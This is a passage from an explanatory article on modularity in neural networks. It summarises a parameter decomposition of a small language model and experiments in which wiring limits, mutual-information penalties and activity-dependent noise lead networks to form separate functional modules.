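Testing many combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out, which makes ordinary ablations misleading. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. A test that removed all the "unimportant" pieces at once could wrongly dismiss both, because removing them together changes nothing. This search would instead remove only one, find that the score had changed, and count both as important. Backups are harder to represent. If either of two pieces is enough, the pressure to keep few pieces would favour marking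 only one as important, and an engineer might then be surprised when removing it had no effect.

### What the pieces recover

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier work had applied the method's predecessor to at most one layer of GPT-2 Small, so as of April 2026 this was the largest language model anyone had fully decomposed this way. The method found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when the pieces replaced its original weights. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

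| Weights used | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100 |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant pieces removed at random, partly or fully | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8 |

Keeping only the important pieces raises perplexity by about 26 per cent, which undoes the benefit of almost nine-tenths of the training. The pieces labelled unimportant therefore matter together, even if each has little effect. The model also has limited resistance to a search for the most damaging way to remove them. After 20 steps of searching, its text still made some sense, but after 160 steps, the difference from its original predictions was about 30 times as large. The researchers argue that perfect resistance would not be desirable, but these results make it risky to treat the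 list of 205 pieces as a full explanation of an output.

Many of the pieces are easy to interpret, and some reveal structure that other methods would miss. In the attention layers, a single piece usually spans several heads. Removing one head at a time would damage parts of several pieces without isolating any of them.

The researchers also used the pieces to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the edit had the effect they intended. This is a promising step towards repairing a located fault, although they describe it as a proof of concept. The decomposition leaves the network as fragile as before. So far it has mainly made a small model easier to understand. It is still unknown whether the same approach can find the cause of a wrong answer in a model a hundred times as large.

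### Wiring, shared information and noise

The methods above impose parts or search for them. Other experiments ask what pressure would make a network develop parts by itself. One obvious candidate is a limit on wiring, but Béna and Goodman's pairs of subnetworks show how strict the limit may have to be. If *p* is the share of possible connections between the two subnetworks that exist, their wiring score is

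*Q* = ½ · (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

At a score of 0.35, which corresponds to *p* = 0.18, Béna and Goodman found little or no specialisation, even though 82 per cent of the connections between the subnetworks had been removed. They suggest that designers who want separate functions may do better to encourage them in some other way.

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, encouraged separate functions directly. They divided a recurrent network's neurons into two groups and penalised the mutual information between them, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. The mutual information is zero if each group stores a different, independent bit, and two bits if both groups store both. On two tasks, remembering two bits and separating two mixed signals, the networks performed well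 and the groups took on different jobs. Their functions separated earlier in training than their wiring, which became only moderately modular. An engineer looking for modules in such a network's connections could therefore miss a division of labour that already exists.

Noise can also produce modules, but only certain kinds of noise. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions of four inputs. During training they added random noise to every neuron, with a variance of

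*σ*² · |*h*|^*α*

where *h* is the neuron's activation. With *α* = 0, the noise is equally strong for all neurons, and the trained networks mixed the four functions. With *α* = 1 or 2, more active neurons are noisier, and the networks developed four separate pathways.

The reason becomes clearer from the average error that the noise adds in a network with one hidden layer:

*σ*² · Σ *Wⱼₖ*² |*hₖ*|^*α*, summed over all outputs *j* and hidden neurons *k*

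With *α* = 0, the noise's effect on the loss depends only on the squared weights. Suppose two neurons each carry one signal to a different output, with a weight of 1 to that output and 0 to the other. The squares add up to 2. If both neurons carry an equal mixture of the signals, all four weights have a size of about 0.71, and the squares again add up to 2, so the noise doesn't favour keeping the signals apart. With a larger *α*, the effect also depends on how active each neuron is, which can favour separate pathways in non-linear networks. In a linear network, even noise with *α* = 2 did not produce them. Qian and colleagues got the same modules without noise by adding a penalty of the same form to the loss.

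These experiments provide some direct evidence that modules reduce fragility. Networks that were already modular withstood noise better than ordinary ones and performed better on inputs outside the range of their training data. But stronger noise during training also increased the networks' error, and the amount of data needed to form modules grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. The task was modular by design, with one input for each function, while a language model has to learn which parts of its task are separate.
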